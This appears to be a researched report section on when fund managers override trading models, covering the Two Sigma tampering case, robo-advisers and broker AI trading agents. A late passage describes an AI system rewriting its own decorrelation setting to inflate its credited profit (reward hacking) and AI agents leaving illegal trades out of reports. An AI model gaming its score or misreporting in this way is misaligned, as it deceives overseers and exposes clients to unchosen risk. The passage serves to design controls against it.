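She can reverse a cut within days. If she switches off a model, she still has to decide whether to sell the shares it bought. A rewrite is the hardest to judge afterwards, because the old returns are weak evidence of how the new version will perform, and researchers who rewrite a model just after a loss may fit it to that loss. An employee who alters a parameter without permission changes the fund in the same way.

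### Broken model or bad luck

After a loss, the manager has to judge whether the model has stopped working or has had ordinary bad luck. Let p be the probability that it is broken. Stopping a broken model saves a further loss L, and stopping a sound one forgoes a gain G. On average, stopping pays when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

which rearranges to

p > G / (G + L)

If a sound model would earn 4% of the fund (G) and a broken one would lose 10% (L), the manager should stop a model when the probability that it is broken exceeds 4/14, or 28.6%. She should therefore stop some models that are probably sound, because a broken model would lose more than a sound one would earn.

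The harder part is estimating p. Suppose that 5% of such models are broken at any time, that a sound model has a month this bad 2% of the time, and that a broken one does 20% of the time. After such a month,

p = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 34.5%

and she should stop. If only 2% of models are broken, the same month gives p = 16.9% and she should carry on. Nobody knows the failure rate of trading models that precisely, so two careful managers can look at the same loss and reach opposite decisions.

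Trading costs raise the threshold. If selling the positions costs 1% of the fund whether or not the model is broken, the threshold becomes (4 + 1)/14, or 35.7%, and the first manager should carry on too. Halving the positions instead of closing them halves both L and G, so the threshold before costs stays the same. The main argument for a partial cut is that a fund using borrowed money can run out of cash before a sound model recovers.

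Under the same rule, a fund should exclude a single share much more readily. Beyond Meat, a maker of meat substitutes, traded at $0.52 on 16 October 2025 and above $3 a few days later, according to Exame's *Meme stocks voltam a pressionar fundos e geram cautela em Wall Street* (2025). A fund that had sold $1 million of the shares short at $0.52 would have lost about $4.8 million when the price reached $3. If a fund expects to earn $10,000 from a position and a price spike would cost it $500,000, it should drop the position once the chance of a spike exceeds 10/510, or about 2%.

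### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many of the most successful quant funds lost large sums within three days. The wider US stock market barely moved on the first two of those days, then fell by almost 3% on the third. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month. Khandani and Lo (2007) investigated the losses in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* by simulating a simple strategy that each day bought the US shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. They assumed $8 of long and short positions for every $1 of investors' money.

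The simulated fund gained 2.01% on Monday 6 August. It then lost 4.64% on Tuesday, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, before gaining 23.67% on Friday. Compounding these returns shows what an override would have cost, if the manager could have sold everything at closing prices:

| Decision | Return for the week |
|---|---|
| Hold throughout | −5.5% |
| Sell everything on Wednesday evening | −13.7% |
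| Sell everything on Thursday evening | −23.6% |

Measured from Thursday evening, G turned out to be 23.67%. If L was the loss from another day like Thursday, 11.43%, the threshold was 23.67/(23.67 + 11.43), or 67%. A manager who used her usual threshold of 28.6% would have stopped too readily. This strategy bets that recent price moves will reverse, so the more that forced selling moved prices away from their usual levels, the more the strategy stood to gain. But she could not know on Thursday that the selling was over, and another two days of it might have left her with nothing to recover.

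Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash for losses on mortgage investments. The sale caused losses at other quant funds, which held similar shares because they used similar data and methods. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused more losses. Khandani and Lo call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Friday's rebound supports this account, since a lasting failure of the forecasts would not have reversed in a day. However, the evidence is indirect because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records. Their strategy also ignored trading costs.

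Khandani and Lo (2011) studied the episode again, using transactions data and portfolios built on five valuation factors. They found that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year, so not every strategy recovered as quickly as the simulated fund. A second simulated strategy, which traded at high frequency, lost money that week but was profitable before and after.

The break-even rule treats a model as either sound or broken, but a fund has at least two models, one that forecasts returns and one that estimates risk, and either can fail without the other. Goldman Sachs's finance chief said at the time that the firm was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If returns followed a normal distribution, even one such day would be practically impossible, so the risk estimates must have been wrong. Khandani and Lo suggest that the estimates left out the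 effect of many funds selling the same shares. The way to correct for that is to borrow less, and a manager who switched off her forecasts instead would have discarded a model that still worked.

### Interventions at Renaissance

Renaissance Technologies, the quant firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has a reputation for leaving its models alone. Public evidence of how strictly it does this comes mainly from unnamed insiders and letters to clients.

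Renaissance's Medallion fund lost almost $1 billion in August 2007, about a fifth of its value, according to a press account quoted in The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016). Executives were about to sell positions when the market rebounded, and Medallion more than made up its losses by the end of the year. If the rebound had come a little later, Renaissance would have made the same costly cut as its rivals.

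Sticking with the system is not always right. *are renaissance technologies just trend followers* (RuleNumberOne, 2019), a thread on an investors' forum, quotes a passage from Gregory Zuckerman's book about the firm. According to the passage, one of the Medallion fund's signals had profited for years by buying rising technology shares, and in March 2000 it indicated that the fund should buy more of them as they began to fall. The Nasdaq index went on to lose more than three-quarters of its value, so a fund that followed such a signal for long would have lost heavily. Cases that end in a quick rebound also make better stories for surviving firms to tell, which biases the record in favour of sticking with the system.

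In 2020, Renaissance's models made a mistake that people often make, with much the same result as selling in March and buying back in June. The firm told clients that its outside funds had too little protection against falling prices in March and too much during the rebound from April to June, because the models had "overcompensated", according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020). By October, its three funds for outside investors had lost between 20% and 27%. The firm moved more staff onto the problem and made it the research team's highest priority.

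Renaissance faced the choice again in 2025. Its largest outside fund, Renaissance Institutional Equities (RIEF), lost 14.39% in October, as Institutional Investor reported, and gained 12.65% in November, according to Taub (2025), which left clients about 3.6% below where they had been at the end of September. An index of quant funds fell only 1.6% in October, so the loss was largely specific to Renaissance. That should have made its managers think it more likely that something in the model was broken, whereas losses shared by every quant fund would have pointed to forced selling, as in 2007.

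The firm then considered rare changes to the models behind RIEF and a smaller outside fund, but none to Medallion, according to the Wall Street Journal as reported by Exame. It was therefore considering a rewrite after the rebound, when the pressure to act had eased. RIEF lost money in the first half of 2026 and then gained 9.2% in July, leaving it up 4.5% for the year, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from these returns whether a rewrite helped, because they don't know what the old version would have earned.

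Clients can also override a fund by withdrawing their money. RIEF's assets fell from nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020 to just under $20 billion in late 2025, and withdrawals probably explain much of the fall.

### Do people stop models too soon?

Experiments suggest that people judge a program's mistakes more harshly than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five studies in which participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then chose whether their reward would depend on the algorithm's next forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the person. In terms of the break-even rule, they overestimated p after each error.

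The finding does not transfer directly to a fund, because a trading model can lose its edge when rivals use it too. The tasks behind the finding included predicting how well business students would do, and those forecasts don't become less accurate when more people use them. Some distrust of a trading model after a loss is therefore reasonable.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A fund could, for example, let managers change any position by up to 5%. Such small adjustments would do little damage and might make managers less likely to abandon the model after a bad month.

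Another approach is to set the stopping point before any loss occurs. Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* reports that many multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among separate teams, make a team start selling once it has lost 5% and may close it after 7.5%. If a sound team earns 5% a year on average with a standard deviation of 5%, and its returns follow a random walk, it has a 13.5% chance (e⁻²) of ever falling 5% below its starting value and a 5% chance (e⁻³) of ever falling 7.5% below. A fund that always closed teams at the 7.5% limit would therefore close about one sound team in twenty, and would eventually close every team whose average return is zero.

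Judging a team after a fixed period can work less well. cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026) reported that Engineers Gate, a quant hedge fund, dismissed most of a team in November 2026 because its performance over 18 months was not good enough. A team as good as the one in the example would have an 11% chance of having lost money after 18 months. The firm knows much about its team besides the returns, but the returns alone would be weak grounds for closing it.

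### Systematic and discretionary returns

If human judgement added much to what models can do, funds run by people should outperform systematic ones. Harvey and colleagues compared the two from 1996 to 2014 and found similar performance after adjusting for exposure to common risks. They concluded that investors have no empirical basis for avoiding systematic funds. LeCompte's *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?* gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Alpha, the yearly return left after fees and that adjustment, was 4.9% for systematic macro funds and 1.6% for discretionary ones. Among equity funds, it was 1.1% for systematic funds and 1.2% for discretionary ones. Harvey was an adviser to Man Group, which sells systematic funds, and his co-author Sandy Rattray worked there, so they had an interest in the result.

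Simona Abis studied US equity mutual funds from 2000 to 2017 and, according to the CFA Institute's summary, concluded that quant funds did better outside recessions and discretionary funds did better during them. This fits the idea that people adapt faster than models when conditions no longer resemble the data the models were trained on. But the period contains only two recessions, so the evidence that discretionary funds do better in recessions is limited.

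Neither study measures the value of overrides. A fund in which people make all the investment decisions differs from a systematic fund in which they step in twice a decade, and the systematic group includes funds whether or not their managers ever stepped in. A proper test would compare a fund's actual returns with those its model would have earned without overrides. Firms can make this comparison but rarely publish it.

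Results from a single month are even weaker evidence of whether models or managers invest better. At the hedge fund firm Marshall Wace, a model-based strategy lost 3.6% in October 2026, while one run by portfolio managers lost 5.4%, according to newmoney's *Βαριές απώλειες για Marshall Wace και Millennium από το sell-off στην AI* (2026). Over the first ten months of the year, however, the managers' strategy gained 5.3% and the model-based one 1.3%.

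### When many funds cut at once

When one fund cuts its positions to protect itself, it can hurt other funds. Suppose ten funds each own $400 million of the same shares, bought with $100 million of clients' money and $300 million of loans, and none may hold shares worth more than four times its clients' money. The price falls by 5%. Each fund loses $20 million, which leaves it with $380 million of shares and $80 million of clients' money, a ratio of 4.75. To get back to four, it has to sell $60 million of shares. Together the funds sell $600 million, and the price falls again.

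A manager who refused to sell would avoid adding to the fall, but a further drop of 21% would wipe out her clients' money. She is better off selling before the other nine do, and they are in the same position. Khandani and Lo argue that in calmer times, too, an agreement among all funds to borrow less would not last, because each could gain by quietly borrowing more. Funds that hold the same shares on borrowed money can face these pressures even if they don't copy one another or share an AI model.

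In March 2025, shares with strong recent performance suddenly did badly, and the losses forced several kinds of hedge fund to reduce risk over two trading days, according to Goldman Sachs' *2026 Hedge Fund Industry Outlook* (2026).

Sources disagree on whether hedge funds worsened the fall in technology shares on 5 November 2026. Hindustan Times says they were not to blame, because they had already cut their positions so far that they sold less that day than on six days of the previous month. Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's view that their selling contributed to the recent turmoil. Both can be right, since weeks of selling may have weakened the market before 5 November, even though the funds sold little that day.

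Much of the selling that autumn involved no override. Volatility-control funds adjust their holdings by a formula:

share of the fund in equities = target volatility / measured volatility

If a $100 million fund targets 10% volatility and measured volatility rises from 12.5% to 25%, its equity share falls from 80% to 40%, and it sells $40 million of equities. Such funds sold about $400 billion of equities between mid-October and late November, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. A manager could have overridden the model and kept the equities, but the fund would then have carried more risk than it had promised its clients.

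### Does a stop that nobody uses count as oversight?

Level 3 on the delegation scale requires that people watch the software and can stop it. A fund that has never overridden its model might be at level 3, or it might have moved to level 4 without anyone noticing. The number of overrides is not enough to tell which. In the earlier example, a sound model has a month bad enough to justify stopping it about once in 50 months, so even an attentive manager could easily go four years without acting.

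Records of decisions not to intervene are better evidence than a list of overrides. Renaissance's near-sale in August 2007 would not appear on such a list, yet it shows that executives were following the losses and were ready to act. A fund could record the date each time its staff considered a stop, along with their estimate of p and their reasons. It could also send staff a simulated loss and time how long they take to halt trading.

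Managers' ability to stop a fund also depends on which warning signs they watch for and how much time they have to act. Managers who look only at losses will miss a model that makes money by breaking its limits, or an AI agent that leaves an illegal trade out of its report. In August 2007, managers had a night between one day's losses and the next to decide what to do. A fund whose agents trade throughout the day may need software that halts trading first, then lets people decide whether to restart it.

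## The Two Sigma case: models altered from inside

An employee can also change a systematic fund's trades by altering a model without permission. US authorities say this happened between 2021 and 2023 at Two Sigma, a New York quant firm founded by John Overdeck and David Siegel in 2001. The firm now manages about $85 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire’s Two Bitter Wars*. Its computers traded on the forecasts of many models, so anyone who could change a model's parameters could redirect clients' money without placing an order.

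### What is settled and what is alleged

In January 2025 the SEC found that Two Sigma had breached its fiduciary duties by failing to fix known weaknesses in its models, and had separately broken a rule that protects whistleblowers (SEC, 2025). Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

In September 2025 the SEC sued a former Two Sigma researcher, Jian Wu. Its complaint, summarised in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), alleges that he secretly manipulated at least 14 models he had created or helped to create. On the same day, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced his indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). None of these charges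 has been proved in court.

The settled order covers the firm's weak controls and the unauthorised changes to 14 live models. Neither Wu's intent nor any deception of his employer has been proven.

### What decorrelation does

A firm with many models gains little from a new one that repeats their forecasts. Quant firms therefore decorrelate new models, subtracting the part of each new forecast that overlaps with existing models' forecasts.

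Suppose the firm puts the combined forecast of its existing models and the forecast of the new model on the same scale, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the two have a correlation of 0.8, the new forecast splits into two parts:

new forecast = 0.8 × existing forecast + 0.6 × independent part

The independent part also has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the existing forecast. Its multiplier has to be 0.6 because the squared multipliers must add up to the new forecast's variance, and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Full decorrelation subtracts 0.8 times the existing forecast, which leaves only 0.6 times the independent part.

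| Share | Existing forecast | New model, before adjustment | New model, after subtracting 0.8 × existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| B | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| C | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

Share B shows why the adjustment matters. The new model's forecast for the share is positive, at +0.9, but lower than its overlap with the old models would predict, so its new information is slightly negative, at −0.3. The $100 million fund from the first section would add this to the old models' forecast of +1.5, get a signal of +1.2 and hold $1.6 million of the share. Without the adjustment, the signal would be 1.5 + 0.9 = +2.4, and the fund would want $2.2 million. The 2% cap would limit the position to $2 million, but to the risk staff it would look like an ordinary large position.

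The 0.8 that the program subtracts is a parameter. Anyone who can edit it can remove the adjustment by setting it to zero, and the model then trades on a partial copy of forecasts the firm already had. The code does not change, so a code review would not detect the edit.

The SEC alleges the same effect in its complaint, saying that Wu presented his models as generating unique forecasts while his changes made them "effectively replicate" the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The example is probably milder than what the SEC alleges, because with a correlation of 0.8, 36% of the unadjusted forecast's variance would still be new.

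### How a copy can earn a bonus

According to Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm*, the authorities say the changes made Wu's models falsely appear to generate "unique alpha", meaning returns that the firm's other models would not have earned.

Suppose that, at full strength, trading the existing forecast earns $10 million a year and trading the new independent part would earn $5 million. After decorrelation, the new model trades the independent part at 0.6 of full strength and earns $3 million. Without decorrelation, it also trades the existing forecast at 0.8 of full strength, which adds $8 million, so it seems to earn $11 million. A firm that pays researchers for what their models earn would credit this model's researcher with almost four times the model's real contribution.

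Some of the additional $8 million may be real profit, because the fund is betting more on forecasts that work. But the firm could have made those bets by giving its old models more weight. It had chosen a lower weight, presumably to limit risk. With the copy running, the fund's exposure to the old forecasts is 1.8 times what the firm intended, so in a bad month it loses 1.8 times as much on them.

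This fits the SEC's claim that the changes made Two Sigma buy and sell securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. It also helps explain how the same kind of change could produce large gains for some clients and large losses for others.

### Four years with an open parameter store

Two Sigma kept the code of its live trading models in a secure file called the Jar, which only the engineering team could update, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. But as the models grew and needed more parameters, researchers began storing large sets of them in a database called celFS, which researchers and various other staff could read and overwrite.

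| Date | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2019 | Employees know that staff can change live parameters without approval | Settled finding |
| November 2021 | The unauthorised changes begin | Settled finding; the charge that Wu made them to deceive is unproven |
| June 2022 | Two Sigma restricts part of the access | Settled finding |
| August 2023 | The changes end, and the firm suspends Wu | Settled finding; press report |
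| October 2023 | Two Sigma tells investors about the losses | Reported disclosure |
| January 2025 | Two Sigma settles with the SEC | Public record |
| September 2025 | Prosecutors and the SEC charge Wu | Public record |

The changes began more than two and a half years after employees had raised the problem, and continued for 14 months after the partial restriction. Some went through a ticket process, in which a researcher asked someone else to make the change, but the process did not include a test of how the change would affect the model.

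The delay may have occurred because the weakness lay where the work of two rival groups met. Overdeck ran the researchers who designed the models, and Siegel ran the engineers who built the systems around them. The firm's original operating agreement required the founders to agree on most decisions, according to Hindustan Times, and their relationship got worse during the pandemic. In a March 2023 regulatory filing, the firm said the tension was affecting employees' ability to carry out key research, engineering and business initiatives. The dispute could plausibly have delayed a fix, but the filing did not mention the parameter store.

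### Losses, gains and pay

The SEC puts the harm to certain clients at about $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Other clients gained more than $400 million. The first press reports gave slightly higher figures, $170 million of losses and $450 million of gains. Levine (2023), in *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator*, remarked that it might be relevant that the gains exceeded the losses.

On the SEC's figures, the altered models produced a net gain of at least $235 million. But one client's gain does not compensate another for a loss. Two Sigma had also exposed all of its clients to bets it had not chosen, and the gains and losses could have been reversed in different market conditions. The firm paid $90 million in civil penalties, $45 million for each of its two advisory companies, which brought its total cost, including the repayment to clients, to $255 million. According to Global Trading,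 the firm responded publicly that it had reported the matter itself in 2023 and repaid its clients.

Wu earned $4.2 million in 2020, before the alleged changes began, $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million for 2022. Prosecutors call the 2022 package inflated, and the SEC says he gained "millions of dollars" from the fraud, but neither announcement includes an estimate of what he would have earned without the changes. Prosecutors also want to seize the Manhattan apartment they say he bought with part of the money, according to Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment*.

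### Wu's reply, and events since

In a court petition in December 2023, Wu identified himself as the employee Two Sigma had described to investors and denied responsibility for the losses. He asked the court to make the firm name the staff who had talked to investors and journalists, so that he could sue them for defamation. As Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports, Wu blamed any loss on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval, and linked the weak controls to the founders' feud. The case ended in 2024 without a public trial of these claims.

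The SEC's later findings support Wu on one point, that the firm's controls were weak and numerous employees had access to the parameters. This could matter at a trial, because an unapproved change is poor evidence of fraud in a firm where such changes are routine. But the U.S. Attorney's Office also alleges acts that are harder to explain as routine. It says Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones once the firm had found them. If prosecutors can prove either allegation, the weak controls would explain how he succeeded but would not excuse him. Otherwise, the case would be much closer to the practice Wu described.

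Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and no trial or judgment has been reported in either case. Two Sigma can now dispute the SEC's findings against it more freely. For decades, companies that settled without admitting the SEC's allegations had to promise not to deny them publicly. The SEC dropped that policy from 21 May 2026 and will not enforce such promises in past settlements, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Governance* (2026). Two Sigma's silence about the findings before then does not show that it agreed with them.

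The founders are still fighting over control. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma’s Feuding Founders Head to Arbitration in Fresh Battle* describes two arbitration claims from August 2026, one of them about whether Siegel's nominee is automatically co-chief executive. Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma explores stake sale amid founders’ governance dispute* reports that in October the firm was considering selling a minority stake to an outside investor to end the dispute. Some large clients have left, including Wisconsin's pension fund, but Two Sigma says its assets are at a record high. Investors as a group have not punished the firm much for the altered models, perhaps because it repaid the losses and its recent returns have been good.

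### Which control would have caught it

Returns are slow to reveal any fault in a model, and here they would have been a poor warning. A loss of $165 million is less than 0.3% of the $60 billion or more that Two Sigma managed when it settled. Only some clients bore the losses, which were therefore a larger share of those funds, but large gains elsewhere would have looked like success.

Locking the parameter store would have stopped direct edits, but not changes made through the ticket process. A daily comparison of the live parameters with the last approved version would also have missed those changes, because an approved ticket makes the altered version the official one. Neither control helps if the tests behind the original approval were misleading, as the indictment alleges.

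| Control | Direct edit to the store | Untested change through a ticket | Misleading test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on the parameter store | Prevents it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Daily comparison with the approved version | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Retest of each change by someone else | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the tester chooses the data |
| Daily check of live forecasts for overlap | Catches copying | Catches copying | Catches copying, but not a model that is merely weak |

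The last control is the most useful for this kind of tampering because it tests the model's output, so it works regardless of how someone altered the model. A decorrelated model's forecasts should have a correlation near zero with the existing forecast. If the model forecasts 1,000 stocks a day, chance would typically move the measured correlation by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. A model with its adjustment removed would have a correlation of 0.8. Even if the forecasts move together so closely that 1,000 stocks are worth only 100 independent ones, 0.8 would still be eight standard errors from zero. One day of forecasts could therefore reveal tampering that might take years to show up in returns.

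Small changes are harder to catch. The true overlap between models drifts as markets change, so a firm might raise an alarm only above a correlation of 0.2. A researcher who knew the threshold could leave about 0.12 of the existing forecast in a new model without triggering the alarm. If 14 models each contained that much and traded at full weight, together they would add 1.7 copies of the existing forecast, so the firm also has to measure the overlap between that forecast and all its new models combined.

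Someone other than the researcher has to run this check, and the researcher must not be able to edit its threshold or records. Logs also need to identify individuals, because a log of a shared account would show that someone had made a change, but not who. In another case, the SEC alleged that staff at the trading firm Virtu used two sets of widely shared usernames and passwords to reach a database of customers' confidential trading information. Virtu accepted a judgment without admitting or denying the allegation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025*.

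The firm could reduce the motive by calculating each bonus from the independent part of a model's forecasts, using its own decorrelation instead of the setting stored with the model. The researcher in the example would then get credit for $3 million whatever he did to the parameter.

### An AI system that can write to its own settings

Suppose the $100 million fund gives an AI system the same job as a Two Sigma researcher, to build a model and keep its parameters up to date, and scores the system on the profit it credits to the model. Let d be the decorrelation parameter, with the same earnings as before:

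credited profit = (0.8 − d) × $10 million + $3 million

The honest setting, d = 0.8, scores $3 million, and d = 0 scores $11 million. At d = −1 the model adds another full copy of the existing forecast and scores $21 million. A program that searches for the highest score will set d as low as its limits allow, which AI researchers call reward hacking. This requires no intent to deceive, only a bad measure of success and write access to the parameter. As with the researcher's bonus, the fund should calculate the score with a decorrelation setting that the system cannot change.

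Deterrence works less well on AI systems than on employees. Two Sigma fired Wu, and he faces up to 20 years in prison on each count. An AI system has no career or liberty to lose. Telling it that someone is watching may not be enough, since such warnings barely restrained the teams of agents that Onyame and colleagues tested.

An AI system would also put more strain on the ticket process. The order against Two Sigma concerns 14 models over 21 months, while such a system could request hundreds of parameter changes a day, too many for anyone to read. Automatic comparison with an approved version would raise an alarm at every normal update, because a system that keeps learning changes its parameters all the time.

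One workable arrangement is to let the system write only to a separate area for proposals. On a fixed schedule, another program tests the proposed parameters on data the system cannot see, measures their overlap with the existing models, and copies them into live trading if they pass. The fund loses some speed, which matters most for forecasts that go stale within days. The arrangement also depends on the system being unable to edit the testing program. Two Sigma protected its code but left the parameters open. A fund could repeat that mistake by locking the live parameters but keeping the test's pass mark in a file the system can change.

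## Robo-advisers and trading agents for ordinary savers

A robo-adviser also manages a saver's money mostly according to stored settings. The firm chooses these settings itself, whereas someone changed Two Sigma's without permission. Since early 2026, several brokers have also let ordinary customers hand an account to an AI agent. These agents usually have far more freedom than robo-advisers, but so far they control very little money compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that robo-advisers manage.

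### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A saver with $10,000 begins by answering questions about her age, her income, when she will need the money and what she would do if her investments fell by a fifth. The service converts her answers into a risk score, and the score into a mix of investments. One textbook rule for the second step is

share in stocks = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

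The firm sets the share of a saver's money in stocks by dividing the expected excess return by the product of her risk aversion and the variance. The expected excess return is how much more the firm expects stocks to earn each year than a safe asset. Variance is the square of volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. Risk aversion is a number the firm works out from the saver's score, and it is higher for savers who dislike losses more. With an expected excess return of 5% and volatility of 16%, the variance is 0.0256. A saver with a risk aversion of 3 gets 0.05 / (3 × 0.0256), or 65% in stocks, and one with a risk aversion of 6 gets 33%.

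Few savers know whether their risk aversion is 3 or 6, so the way the firm scores their answers matters a great deal. If the safe asset earns 2% a year, $10,000 grows over 30 years to an average of $46,400 with 65% in stocks, the share for a risk aversion of 3, and $29,300 with 33%, the share for a risk aversion of 6. The firm's forecasts also matter. At a risk aversion of 3, the share in stocks falls from 65% to 52% if the firm expects an excess return of 4% instead of 5%, or to 42% if it expects volatility of 20% instead of 16%.

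Robo-advisers typically prepare a few model portfolios, each a fixed mix of index funds for a range of risk scores, so two savers with the same score hold the same funds.

The first is rebalancing. Suppose the saver holds $6,500 of stock funds and $3,500 of bond funds, and the stock funds rise by 20% to $7,800. Stocks are now 69% of her $11,300. A program that tolerates a drift of three percentage points sells $455 of stock funds and buys bond funds to get back to 65%, while one that tolerates five points does nothing.

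The program's other job is tax-loss harvesting. If a fund that cost the saver $3,000 falls to $2,400, the program sells it and buys a similar one. She stays invested and has a $600 loss to set against gains elsewhere, which saves her $90 at a tax rate of 15%. US rules disallow the loss if she buys a "substantially identical" security within 30 days, so the replacement has to differ a little. Most of the saving is only a delay in paying tax, because the new fund has a lower purchase price and will produce a larger taxable gain later. If she pays the $90 ten years later and earns 5% a year on it meanwhile, she keeps about $57.

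### Schwab's cash setting

Charles Schwab, a large US broker, launched a robo-adviser in March 2015 that charged no advisory fee. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. But its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

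Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports that the SEC found Schwab had set the cash level for business reasons and to make up for the fee it didn't charge. By 2018 the firm had made almost $46 million this way, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel.

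Schwab's robo-adviser portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of their money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). If cash earned three percentage points a year less than the investments it replaced, a client with $10,000 lost $18 a year at the lowest cash level and $88 at the highest. A rival that charged 0.25% would have taken $25 a year. The client could have seen that fee on her statement, but the lost returns would have been hard to notice in a portfolio whose value might move by hundreds of dollars in a month.

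Schwab's three subsidiaries agreed in June 2022 to pay $187 million, about four times what the bank had earned on the cash by 2018. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that the software malfunctioned. It put into cash the share of each portfolio that people at Schwab had chosen. A test of the code would have found no fault, so finding the problem required comparing the cash setting with the firm's own research and with what the firm told clients.

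### What happens to savers who adopt one

Even a poorly set robo-adviser may serve a saver better than her own choices did. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurna Prabhala and Alberto Rossi (2019) studied a broker's customers who adopted a tool that proposed trades in shares. Customers who had owned fewer than five stocks diversified more, took less risk and got better returns. Those who had owned more than ten traded more afterwards, but their average performance did not change. Both groups became less prone to common mistakes such as chasing trends, but still made them.

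*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Stephen Utkus, 2020) examined a US service that combines an algorithm with human advisers. The service moved clients out of individual stocks and expensive funds into cheap index funds, and their returns improved relative to the risk they took. Inexperienced investors, frequent traders and people with a lot of idle cash benefited most. Utkus worked for the fund company Vanguard, which sells such a service.

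Both results are plausible, since a person with three stocks has a lot to gain from owning hundreds. But people choose when to sign up, and some may do so after deciding to invest more carefully. Part of the gain also comes from index funds, which a saver can buy without an adviser.

There is much less evidence on how often savers override a fully automated service. They do so mainly by changing their risk score or withdrawing money, and they can lose money by doing either at the wrong time. Suppose stocks fall by 30% and then recover completely, while bonds earn nothing. A saver with $10,000, 65% of it in stocks and the rest in bonds, has $8,050 at the bottom. If she leaves the service to rebalance as designed, she ends with about $10,290. If she panics at the bottom and retakes the questionnaire, the service correctly follows its rules and cuts her stocks to 33%, and she ends with about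 $9,190.

### Brokers open accounts to AI agents

With a trading agent, the customer writes the instructions in ordinary English. The broker Public began offering agents to selected customers in March 2026. Its AI asks follow-up questions and turns the request into fixed rules. The customer must approve the rules, and the agent cannot trade outside them, according to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026). She can read a log of everything the agent does and can pause, edit or stop the agent, but she is solely responsible for deciding whether the strategy suits her, according to Public (2026).

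In one sample request from the brokerage Public, the agent buys call and put options that expire the same day if SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, falls by more than 1% in the first half hour of trading. A call gains value when the price rises and a put when it falls. If both have a strike price equal to SPY's current price and cost $3 a share each, SPY has to move by more than $6 by the close for the customer to make money. If it ends the day where it was, she loses everything she paid. She can easily check that the agent has interpreted the rule correctly, but it is much harder to know whether the rule is any good.

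Moomoo, a broker owned by the Nasdaq-listed Hong Kong group Futu, lets customers connect an outside agent such as Claude Code. In Australia and New Zealand, customers have to authorise each of the agent's orders with a password, according to Moomoo (2026). In the United States, the system starts in a simulated account, and Moomoo warns that algorithmic trading can produce losses faster than other kinds of trading. In its US announcement, Moomoo promises that users keep authority over every transaction but doesn't mention a password for each order.

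In May 2026 Robinhood, which has about 29 million customers, let them connect their own agents to a separate account, which could trade only shares at first. In September it added agents to its app that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time and can choose to confirm each order, but do not have to. An agent can also run a "Loop", a standing task such as looking for trades overnight. Robinhood warns that agents' strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

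eToro uses a similar arrangement, in which agents trade in sub-accounts with set budgets and risk limits, as Finance Magnates' *Moomoo Joins the Agentic Investing Club, a Month Behind eToro* describes.

### How much money the agents have

Robinhood customers had put more than $250 million into agentic accounts by late October, according to a Chinese translation of its earnings call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The platform held nearly $400 billion, so these accounts had about 0.06% of the money. Customers had opened more than 150,000 of them by late September, so the average was roughly $1,700 each, or less if customers opened more in the following month.

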